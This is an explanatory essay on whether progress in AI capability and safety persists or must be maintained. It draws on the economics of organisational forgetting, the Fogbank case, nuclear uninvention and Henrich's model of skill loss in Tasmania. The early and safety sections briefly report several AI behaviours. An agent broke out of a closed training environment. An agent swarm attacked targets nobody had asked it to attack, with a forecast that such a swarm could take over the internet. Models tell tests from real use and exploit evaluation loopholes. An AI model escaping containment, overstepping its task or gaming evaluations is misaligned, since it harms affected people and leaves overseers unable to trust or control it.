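# Can progress in AI capabilities and AI safety be assumed, or must it be maintained?

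## What it means for progress to hold, stall or reverse

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people can do with tools, techniques and organised knowledge. It can stall, meaning that it stops or nearly stops while people keep what they have achieved. It can also reverse, so that people can no longer do something they once could. Economists and historians who study the subject mostly think that progress depends on skilled people, money, institutions and continued practice, and that any of these can fail. Progress can seem to happen by itself because most people alive today have seen a great deal of it and little stalling or reversal. The question of whether progress continues by itself also arises for artificial intelligence (AI), both for what AI systems can do and for the methods meant to keep them safe.

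In late 2026 AI was advancing fast, and some of the people building it wanted to slow down. In November an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes that proof alongside two announcements made on 30 November. Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new top model to improve later ones, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had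 suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September, when one agent broke out of a closed training environment.

Governments were also discussing the matter, with less agreement. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain planned to use its G20 presidency to broker a global deal. Experts consulted that month for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) expected no slowdown agreement between the American and Chinese presidents. Investors also had doubts. Anthropic's shares dipped below their $83 offering price in late November, though they rose about 8% in early trading on news of the waiting period, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

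### Three claims that sound like one

Someone who expects progress in AI to continue may mean any of three things. The retention claim is that people will keep the abilities they have now. The advance claim is that those abilities will go on growing. The pace claim is that they will grow as fast as they do today.

Most of the November argument was about how fast AI should advance, and it hardly touched on whether existing progress would be retained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow development but calls stopping it both infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Critics such as Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, object to the advance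 itself. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop the car, and he thinks a 14-day wait barely touches the brake. Parekh notes that Amodei's proal for a law is 60 to 90 days.

An example shows how much the claims differ. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Later systems have exceeded both figures, but they keep the arithmetic simple if we treat the increase as a tripling in one year. Here are four things that could have happened in the following year.

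| Task length one year later | Retention | Advance | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | holds | holds | holds |
| 40 minutes | holds | holds | fails |
| 30 minutes (a stall) | holds | fails | fails |
| 15 minutes (a reversal) | fails | fails | fails |

All four rows fit the same two measurements. If an engineer now shows that a stored copy of the 30-minute system still runs perfectly, that is good evidence for retention, and it rules out the last row as long as somebody keeps the copy and a machine to run it on. It doesn't help us choose among the other three rows, because a working copy of an old system doesn't show that anyone is building a better one. A new system that manages 40 minutes would confirm the advance claim for that year but refute the pace claim.

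Rapid growth in a headline measure is weaker evidence than it seems that earlier abilities have been kept. If the length of task a model can complete reaches 90 minutes, that number is necessarily above 30. But ability is a collection of many skills, and an average can rise while one of the skills behind it disappears. A new model may handle longer programming jobs than its predecessor and do worse at some other task.

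Bengio and colleagues described a wide range of plausible paths for progress between 2026 and 2030, none of them a reversal. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI sped up AI research.

### Growth before and after 1800

Economic history shows that a society can keep its inventions without continuing to build on them. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Enflo and Hassler, 2025), a popular account of that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces income per person in England and Sweden from 1300 to 1700. Income sometimes rose and sometimes fell, with almost no discernible growth over the four centuries. The printing press and Newton's laws of motion both date from this period. People still knew how to print, but the new ideas did not lead to a continuing flow of improvements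 and applications.

Since the early nineteenth century, income per person has grown by around 1.5% a year in Sweden and the United Kingdom, and by almost 2% in many industrialised countries. At 1.5%, income doubles in about 47 years and grows about twentyfold in two centuries, while at 2% it doubles in 35 years and grows more than fiftyfold. A difference of half a percentage point is hard to notice in any one year, so a slowdown can do a great deal of damage before people agree that it has happened.

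Bruno Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that short bursts of growth, known as efflorescences, occurred before 1800, but none lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters erased the gains. These disasters certainly destroyed prosperity, but they may not have reversed technical progress, because a society can become poorer without forgetting its techniques. Techniques can also improve slowly while income per person stays flat, since better farming may feed more people without making each of them richer. Income per person is therefore a loose measure of technical ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, puts the human population at about 5 million ten thousand years ago and about 200 million by the year 1, and he credits technology with much of the long-run change in population size.

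In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize lessons* (2025), Hassler, who chaired the prize committee, drew on the laureates' work to urge societies to uphold the mechanisms behind creative destruction. In this process, new products and firms displace old ones, and he warned that societies could fall back into stagnation without those mechanisms. The historical record partly supports his warning, since sustained growth is recent and unusual in human history. But the world has gone through only one such take-off, and we can't calculate from a single case how likely that growth is to end.

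### What an AI ability is made of

Codified knowledge is knowledge that has been recorded so that others can use it without meeting the people who recorded it, as in a textbook, a blueprint or a computer program. It survives for as long as somebody keeps a readable copy. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully capture, such as much of a surgeon's skill. It is lost if no living practitioner passes it on.

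AI has an unusual mixture of the two. Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up an AI model. They are stored in a file, and a copy is as good as the original. Few technologies have anything comparable, and an experienced shipyard, for example, can't be copied. But running the weights takes compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running AI systems, and compute requires chips, electricity and people to maintain both. Training a better model takes far more compute, along with research skill that the old weights may not contain. If a laboratory lost its whole staff, someone else could still run its last model, but it is much less clear that they could make the next one.

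That distinction may be weakening. Amodei attributes much of the acceleration he saw in 2026 to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. To the extent that models can do the research themselves, some of the know-how that only people used to have is stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. This would make AI progress harder to lose or stop than earlier kinds of progress.

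### Who expects what

Two writers on technology are the most optimistic that inventions, once made, are retained. Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *Technologies Don't Go Extinct* that no invention has vanished from the whole world, because someone somewhere still makes new copies of each one. Étienne Fortier-Dubois takes a milder view in *We rarely lose technology*, making an exception for small, isolated cultures.

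César Hidalgo, who studies how economies learn, seems at first to contradict them. In the Financial Times article *How economies forget*, he compares knowledge economies to treadmills, which knock down anyone who stops running. In his view, knowledge resides in people and teams, and manuals are a poor substitute for practice.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing views of who has to keep the ability. Kelly asks whether anybody on Earth can still make a thing, while Hidalgo asks whether a particular country or company can. After the United States retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it relied on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts for nearly a decade. Humanity could still put people into orbit, but the United States could not do it on its own. For AI safety, Hidalgo's narrower question is often the one that matters, because a careful testing method that survives in one laboratory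 doesn't protect against a dangerous model in another.

The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Carl Benedikt Frey study whether progress continues and how fast, and both emphasize institutions. Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, holds that sustained growth needs a society open to change as well as a flow of useful knowledge, according to Enflo and Hassler's summary. Frey's book *How Progress Ends* is about what happens when institutions stop new ideas from transforming society. Growth can be disappointing even when technology is powerful. In *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a Chicago Booth interview about the book, Frey pointed out that the web and the personal computer brought only about a decade of faster productivity growth, mostly in the United States.

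Bostrom considers the longest timescale. He proposes, in his Technological Completion Conjecture, that if development efforts in science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide.

In Bostrom's view, neglect only delays a technology. If nobody funds the direct route to some capability, researchers may reach it by an indirect one, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. Funding and policy can change the order and timing of technologies in the short term, but he does not think they change which ones are eventually developed.

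The conjecture depends entirely on E, so it is much weaker than the claim that technology is inevitable, which people sometimes take it to mean. Bostrom notes that a reader could accept the conjecture and still believe that development efforts will at some point effectively cease. Human extinction would end them, and a lasting collapse of civilisation might. The conjecture could also be false even if E holds. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere, for example because of a permanent, well-enforced ban on one kind of AI.

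Bostrom's conjecture also puts no bound on t, so a stall of a thousand years would not refute it. It concerns obtaining a capability and does not guarantee that people keep it afterwards. It is therefore a version of the advance claim with no deadline, and it offers almost no support for the pace claim. Bostrom is also wary of the word "progress" because it suggests that things are getting better, and greater technological power is not by definition an improvement.

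### Why safety needs a separate verdict

AI capability is what an AI system can do when people run it and use it well. AI safety consists of the methods and practices that keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against human intentions. Bostrom's argument shows one way capability can advance ahead of safety. If reliable safety methods are possible, his conjecture may well cover them along with everything else, but it doesn't specify the order in which technologies arrive, and he accepts that the results of completion may depend on that order. A safety method that arrives ten years after the system that needed it is too late to prevent any harm the system caused in those years.

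Retaining a capability also differs from retaining a safety method. A model that could prove a theorem last year can still prove it, since neither the theorem nor the weights have changed, but a safety method has to work on each new model. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished a test from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a good result was weaker evidence that a model was safe. Over the same period, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Formal commitments therefore grew while one of the main ways to check them became less reliable.

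When capabilities stall, people keep what they had, but when safety stalls while capabilities advance, they are worse off each year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) makes this the core of its case for slowing down. Its main example is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with no worse inclinations could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That forecast may be wrong, and he runs a company with a large stake in how governments respond, but his argument depends only on the same fault doing more harm in a more capable system.

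OpenAI's proposal would loosen limits on AI capabilities as safety methods improve and require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. Constantin noted that the proposal does not specify where to set the first limit, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to one that did not.

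## What happens to know-how when practice stops

People pass on tacit knowledge mainly by working alongside newcomers, so when the work stops, the learning and teaching stop too. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in a passage that Benkard quotes in *Learning and Forgetting*, wrote that organisations "remember a routine largely by exercising it". Researchers have estimated how much of its experience a factory loses when it produces less. Their estimates range from nearly all of it in a year to possibly none.

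### The learning curve, with forgetting added

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright published evidence that the cost of an airframe fell as the total number produced went up. Economists usually write the relationship like this:

L = A · E^(−b)

L is the labour needed to make one unit, and E is the producer's experience. A is the labour needed when E equals 1, and b determines how steeply labour falls as experience grows. In the simplest version, E is the number of units made so far. Based on Wright's figures, engineers adopted a "20% learning curve", on which every doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20%. That makes b about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

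Wright was careful not to call this result a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. His caution was sensible, because costs can also fall for reasons that have little to do with learning, such as better machines.

The simple version also has an odd consequence. An aircraft built thirty years ago adds as much to experience as one built last month, so experience can never fall. A factory that closed for a decade would reopen exactly as efficient as on the day it shut. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, who study how organisations learn, dealt with this by letting experience wear away:

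E(next month) = δ · E(this month) + output this month

Here δ (delta) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the factory forgets nothing.

Suppose that δ is 0.95 and that a factory builds two aircraft a month. It loses 5% of its experience each month and gains 2 units. The loss and the gain balance when experience reaches 40, because 5% of 40 is 2. Experience then stays at 40, whether the factory has built 400 aircraft or 4,000. If production stops for a year, about 54% of the experience is left, because 0.95^12 is about 0.54. The table shows the effect on labour, assuming a 20% learning curve.

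| Situation | Experience | Labour per aircraft (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft a month for many years | 40 | 100 |
| After a year without production | 21.6 | 122 |
| After another year, back at two a month | 30.1 | 110 |
| One aircraft a month for many years | 20 | 125 |

A year after the restart, the factory is building as many aircraft as before but still needs 10% more labour for each. For the same reason, Benkard expects a recession to hold productivity down even after output has recovered. The factory in the last row never closed, yet it ends up less efficient than one that has just reopened after a year's closure. In this model, a producer that keeps practising can still lose know-how, because the amount it retains depends on how much it practises.

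The equation treats experience as one quantity and doesn't distinguish workers who forget from those who leave. It also has no threshold below which a craft dies out, a possibility that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has modelled.

### An airliner that became harder to build

Forgetting is hard to detect in a factory that runs at a steady pace. As Benkard points out, the same figures might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with some. Earlier researchers had mostly studied military aircraft, which tend to come off the line at a steady rate. Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied passenger jet, offered a better test because demand for it was erratic. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, and annual output ranged from 4 to 42.

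Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of the direct labour that went into each aircraft. At first the hours followed a normal learning curve. Number 112, which Lockheed built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again, peaking at number 181 in March 1980.

A learning curve without forgetting fitted the first 112 aircraft well but the full series badly. When Benkard added δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, the sum of squared errors, a measure of how poorly the model fits the data, fell from 12.9 to 2.9. The first estimate of δ was 0.952, which implies that 55% of experience remains after a year. But this estimate overstated forgetting. Lockheed had begun making a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978, just when hours were rising, and some of the extra hours came from building an unfamiliar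 aircraft. When Benkard allowed experience to carry over only partly from one version to the other, the estimate of δ rose to 0.96, which implies that 61% remains after a year.

Only about 70% of experience carried over between the two versions of the aircraft, although they were similar and the same plants built both. Benkard estimates that the first aircraft of the new version took about 25% more labour than another of the old version would have. People can therefore lose some of their know-how even when they move to a closely related product.

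A union contract helps to explain why Lockheed lost know-how so quickly. When the company cut jobs, senior workers could take junior workers' jobs, and those junior workers could in turn displace others. When it expanded, it had to fill vacancies from within if possible, so one opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. After layoffs and rehiring, many workers who had stayed were doing jobs they had never done before.

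Benkard tested other explanations for the rise in hours per aircraft. Workers went on strike in late 1977, but hours peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had been paying idle workers during the slump, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output had recovered. A model without forgetting, which added an extra cost for making two versions at once, fitted almost as well overall, with squared errors of 2.4 against 2.3 for the full forgetting model. Benkard rejected it because the new version became steadily harder to build for about two years, while output was rising and the range of versions stayed the same. That is a good reason, although it rests on a small number of aircraft.

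In *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski argue that the case for forgetting is overstated and that simpler explanations do at least as well. The three economists compared Lockheed's L-1011 with the MD-80 made by its competitor McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs. Costs on both production lines rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal, as Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*. The economists also built a model that accounted for strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, whose owners sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. The model matched MD-80 costs closely without any forgetting, and forgetting played a much smaller role in its explanation of L-1011 costs.

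The evidence from strikes is weaker than it looks, because the same people return to the same jobs after a strike, whereas Lockheed's layoffs scattered them. Even at Benkard's rate of forgetting, a complete three-month stop would also leave 88% of experience and raise labour per aircraft by only about 8%, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary disruption. The point about parts shortages is more serious, but Kleiner and his colleagues had no data on Lockheed's shortages and used a substitute measure. They still concluded that forgetting was real and important, though less influential than earlier work suggested. Benkard's figure of 39% of experience lost in a year is probably best treated as a high estimate.

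### How much did the wartime shipyards forget?

The most famous estimates of forgetting come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple applied their equation to the yards and found extremely fast forgetting. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo's book, which puts their estimate at about 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that closed for a year would have to start again almost from scratch.

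Peter Thompson went back to the records in the National Archives and found reasons to doubt the standard account of learning and forgetting in the Liberty shipyards. Thompson (2001), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of learning changed after counting the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality. Thompson (2007), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found rates of forgetting that were far below earlier estimates and "may well be zero". It controlled for changes in the mix of ships. A yard needs more labour when it switches to an unfamiliar vessel, and a model that ignores the switch will count the extra labour as forgetting. Benkard's first estimate for the L-1011 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

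Hidalgo, in the Financial Times, credits Thompson with finding that the yards lost 3% to 6% of their knowledge every month, but Thompson's own summary is much more cautious. The most likely explanation is that 3% to 6% describes the best estimates from some versions of the model, while other versions, or the margins of error, include zero. If so, the range fairly describes part of the work but leaves out its main point, that the yards may not have forgotten anything. Hidalgo also converts the range to a loss of roughly 40% to 50% a year, but compounding gives 31% to 52%.

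| Estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% |
| Popular figure for Thompson, Liberty ships | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Thompson's lowest possibility, Liberty ships | 0% | 100% |

The estimates fell as researchers got more detailed data and accounted for more of the other things that change in a factory. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises, all of which were labour-intensive and had high staff turnover. A business that keeps more of its knowledge in machines or software may lose know-how more slowly.

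AI companies might forget faster or slower than aircraft factories, and nobody has a good estimate of the rate. But even at Benkard's rate of 4% a month, they would lose little experience over the pauses they announced in 2026. Anthropic would lose about 6% of its experience during the six-week delay to its next training run if all work stopped, and delaying one training run doesn't stop all work. At that rate, a complete halt of three years would leave only 23% of the experience.

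### Leaving and forgetting

An organisation can lose know-how because experienced people leave or because those who stay get out of practice. The data on ships and aircraft can't separate these two causes. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates them using records on ambulance companies and the people who worked for them. Both effects were sizable, and staff turnover had twice the effect of individual skill decay.

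If those proportions hold elsewhere, about two-thirds of forgetting comes from people leaving, and refresher training for those who remain can address only the other third. Managers would then preserve more know-how by persuading experienced people to stay, or at least to overlap with their successors, than by refresher training. But ambulance work may not be typical, because crews practise on every shift and those who stay have little chance to lose their skills. Forgetting by individuals could matter much more in a trade where the work has stopped or machines have taken it over.

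Hidalgo's two best-known examples are about teams breaking up. When the United States retired the Space Shuttle, it also disbanded the people who had kept it flying. It then paid SpaceX and Boeing billions of dollars to regain the ability to launch astronauts, and a 2019 NASA audit found the effort about two years behind schedule. The spending and delay don't measure forgetting very well, because the companies were developing new spacecraft, and such projects often run late even with experienced teams.

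In 2008, the entrepreneur Florian Kaps acquired the last Polaroid film factory, along with its original equipment, when it was about to close. The aim was to make an existing kind of product again, and Kaps kept a small crew of experienced staff, but they still took years to make high-quality colour film. Part of the difficulty was that some ingredients of the old film were no longer on the market. Keeping the machines and a few of the experts was not enough, because the process also depended on outside suppliers.

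### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, then ended production and dismantled the plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed more of the material. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left.

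NNSA had foreseen the danger and planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. In the meantime, it intended to practise in a small pilot plant that had survived. It also considered developing a substitute that would be easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor, also out of practice, underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Funding for work at the pilot plant ran out after 2003 and returned in 2004, but staff did less there than NNSA had planned. NNSA dropped the substitute early on because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, even though it had warned, in its own review of an earlier warhead programme, that such confidence is often misplaced.

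In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of that on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on the substitute, which it had revived. The remaining $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining the technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

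Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, later published an account of the cause, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* highlights its central finding, which is that the new process included a step that cleaned one ingredient of an impurity the finished material needed. The original process had left the impurity in, but the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that it mattered.

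This makes Fogbank a stranger case than the usual one, in which experts retire without writing down what they know. Fuller records might have preserved a clue, but the original staff couldn't have recorded the impurity's role because they didn't know about it. They had succeeded by repeating a process that worked as long as nobody changed the wrong step. After an interruption, their successors couldn't tell which changes were harmless.

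NNSA denied that it had ever forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had met the ordinary difficulties of starting to produce a complex material. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the task, but said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

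Parts of the GAO report support the agency's account, though the agency had an obvious reason to play down its failures after auditors criticised it. The plant opened a year late, and GAO noted that this closely matched the warhead's one-year delay. If the plant had opened on schedule, the engineers might have found the missing impurity without delaying the warhead. So although the problem came from lost know-how, much of the delay was probably due to poor management.

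According to Nukewatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, people used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the United States should design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. Nukewatch replied that NNSA had only needed to give production enough attention. Both sides had some evidence, since the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank for some years but regained it within about a year of discovering the faulty batches.

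Existing warheads remained in storage while Fogbank was out of production, and stored model weights would likewise survive a break in AI research. But the instructions for training a new model, like the Fogbank recipe, may leave out a choice that nobody on the original team realised was important.

### Can people uninvent a technology?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a limited sense, even though the physics is in textbooks. They interviewed weapon designers and concluded that designers also relied on judgement, which they had developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with this judgement would retire, and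 anyone who wanted nuclear weapons afterwards would have to reinvent them.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a bomb depends partly on know-how that people learn through practice and that can be lost when practice stops. It finds support in the history of the countries that built the bomb after the United States. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, yet it took more than five years to get from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. The wartime American project took less time, even though its scientists began without knowing whether a bomb would work. But the Americans also spent far more money and employed far more people, so Britain's slower progress may reflect a smaller budget and workforce as well as missing know-how.

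By contrast, the Nth Country Experiment showed that capable newcomers could recover at least part of bomb designers' knowledge without learning from the people who had it. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

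The experiment tested less than people sometimes claim. The physicists never had to manufacture anything, and when they wanted the result of a test, laboratory specialists worked out what it would have been. The physicists were also designing a basic weapon, while the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed mostly dealt with advanced ones. Fogbank suggests that manufacturing can be the harder part to recover. The two findings are compatible, since a future team might quickly recover a technology's general design and then spend years struggling with its materials.

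MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote soon after the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, when it was unclear how the laboratories would respond. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, describes how weapons scientists rebuilt confidence in their expertise by relying more on computer simulation and smaller experiments in place of full tests. On this view, an organisation that is losing one form of practice can sometimes replace it with another.

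The history of the Fogbank substitute gives some support to this revision. According to GAO, computer models at Los Alamos in 2000 were too crude to show that another material would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. By 2007, better models had given the engineers more confidence in alternatives. Some knowledge that had once depended on tests was being built into software, which is easier to copy than a designer's judgement. But people still had to decide whether to trust the software, and the old test results remained the best check on it.

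Weapons plants also differed greatly in how much they wrote down. Rocky Flats in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores now in the American stockpile before production stopped in 1989. Its staff left hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures, which Coggeshall (2020) describes in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*. A research centre at Los Alamos National Laboratory now collects and curates past data for future work. Such an archive can save a new team from repeating old experiments, but the team still has to practise. The engineers who relearned how to make Fogbank may have come to understand the material better than its original makers did, because they had to find out why the old process worked.

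## How many skilled people a technique needs

Factories lose skills when work slows or experienced people leave. A craft can also decay while people practise it every day, if each generation copies it slightly wrong and there are too few learners to make up the loss. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a model in which a skill improves above a certain number of learners and decays below it. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania had such simple tools when Europeans arrived. Anthropologists and archaeologists have disputed both the model and his account of Tasmania.

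### Copying the best

In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the best practitioner of the previous one. Most end up less skilled than their teacher, because watching an expert reveals only part of what the expert knows. The parameter α (alpha) measures the usual shortfall. Learners also make different guesses and mistakes, and β (beta) measures how widely their results spread. A few surpass the teacher by luck, and the best of them teaches the next generation.

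A larger group of learners is more likely to include someone exceptional. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. He then derives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners in contact with one another, ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having N attempts to choose from. They cancel out when the number of learners is

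N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) gives the example of a master archer who scores 150 on a test and trains a class of novices, whose typical score afterwards is about 30. That makes α 120, and if β is 20, the ratio α/β is 6. Each student then has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of beating the master. In a class of 1,000, two or three students probably will, and the formula gives an expected best score of about 180. In a class of 10, the expected best score is about 88. If the student with that score becomes the next master, the following class learns from a much weaker archer.

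The next table compares two skills in a population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800. The changes are in multiples of β.

| Skill | α/β | Learners needed | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 8 | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Easier | 5 | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |

The harder skill improves in the large population and decays in the small one, while the easier skill improves in both. A society that loses members, or loses touch with its neighbours, could therefore forget its most difficult techniques and still get better at simple ones. If someone rediscovered the harder skill, they would pass on a slightly worse version, and it would decay again.

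The threshold rises steeply with difficulty. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so a skill with a ratio of 10 needs more than 12,000. Better teaching that cut the ratio from 8 to 7 would lower the threshold to about 620, and the population of 800 could then keep the harder skill without growing.

### What the Tasmanians stopped making

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the islanders then lived in isolation until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. By then they had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians about 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and barbed spears. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 4,000 people, of whom about 800 were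 potential learners of any one craft. The smaller figure leaves out children and older people, and also one sex, because men and women did different work.

The Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools, but archaeologists have found signs that they lost others. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. People had probably used some of them to make warm clothes. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and grease on their bare skin, while mainlanders in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks.

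Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of Tasmanians' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but fish bones disappear from the archaeological record by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans later offered them fish, Tasmanians refused it with disgust. Their stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, which we would expect if simple techniques can improve while harder ones decay.

The evidence about fishing is the least secure. Another archaeologist, Everett Bassett, has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich points out that seal bones still appear in the record after fish bones disappear, and that his argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished.

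### Did they need better tools?

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), Dwight Read argues that the islanders' tools were good enough for the work they had to do. On this view, they dropped techniques because they had changed how they obtained food, and the number of experts had little effect.

Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, explain why some peoples make more elaborate tools than others. A one-piece spear is a compromise, because a single piece of wood has to do several jobs. Adding parts lets a hunter design each part for one job, but it takes more work. That work is worth doing where a failed hunt is dangerous, as in the Arctic, where the season of plentiful food is short. People who move camp often have a reason to keep their tools simple. Using the length of the growing season and how often groups moved, Read accounted for about 96% of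 the variation in parts per tool among 18 hunter-gatherer groups. However, he left out two groups as outliers and fitted separate lines to two clusters of nine, which makes the figure less impressive than it sounds.

Read and Andersson think Tasmanians stopped making bone tools because a warmer climate let them do without the clothes they had used the tools to make. They date the loss to around 8,000 years ago, when this would make sense. But Henrich dates it more than 4,000 years later, and *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), which also rejects his account of Tasmania, puts it at about 4,000 years ago.

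Henrich answers the ecological argument by comparing Tasmania with similar places. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived farther south, in a cold maritime climate, and hunted similar animals. They had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and bark canoes with proper paddles. In his reply to Read, he took each people's most complex tool in each of four categories and added up the parts. The Tasmanian total was 7, while the total predicted from climate was 27.4. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 against a prediction of 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, another northern island, had the same climate score as the Tiwi but kept in touch with the mainland, and their tools were about as complex as predicted.

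Henrich also found that Read had replaced the published temperature score for Tasmania, 12.62, with 19.12, which put the island in the tropics. Read had not adjusted any other group's score in this way. Climate explained half the variation in Henrich's own analysis, but it doesn't explain why Tasmanian tools were so much simpler than those across the strait.

### Did the hardest skills go first?

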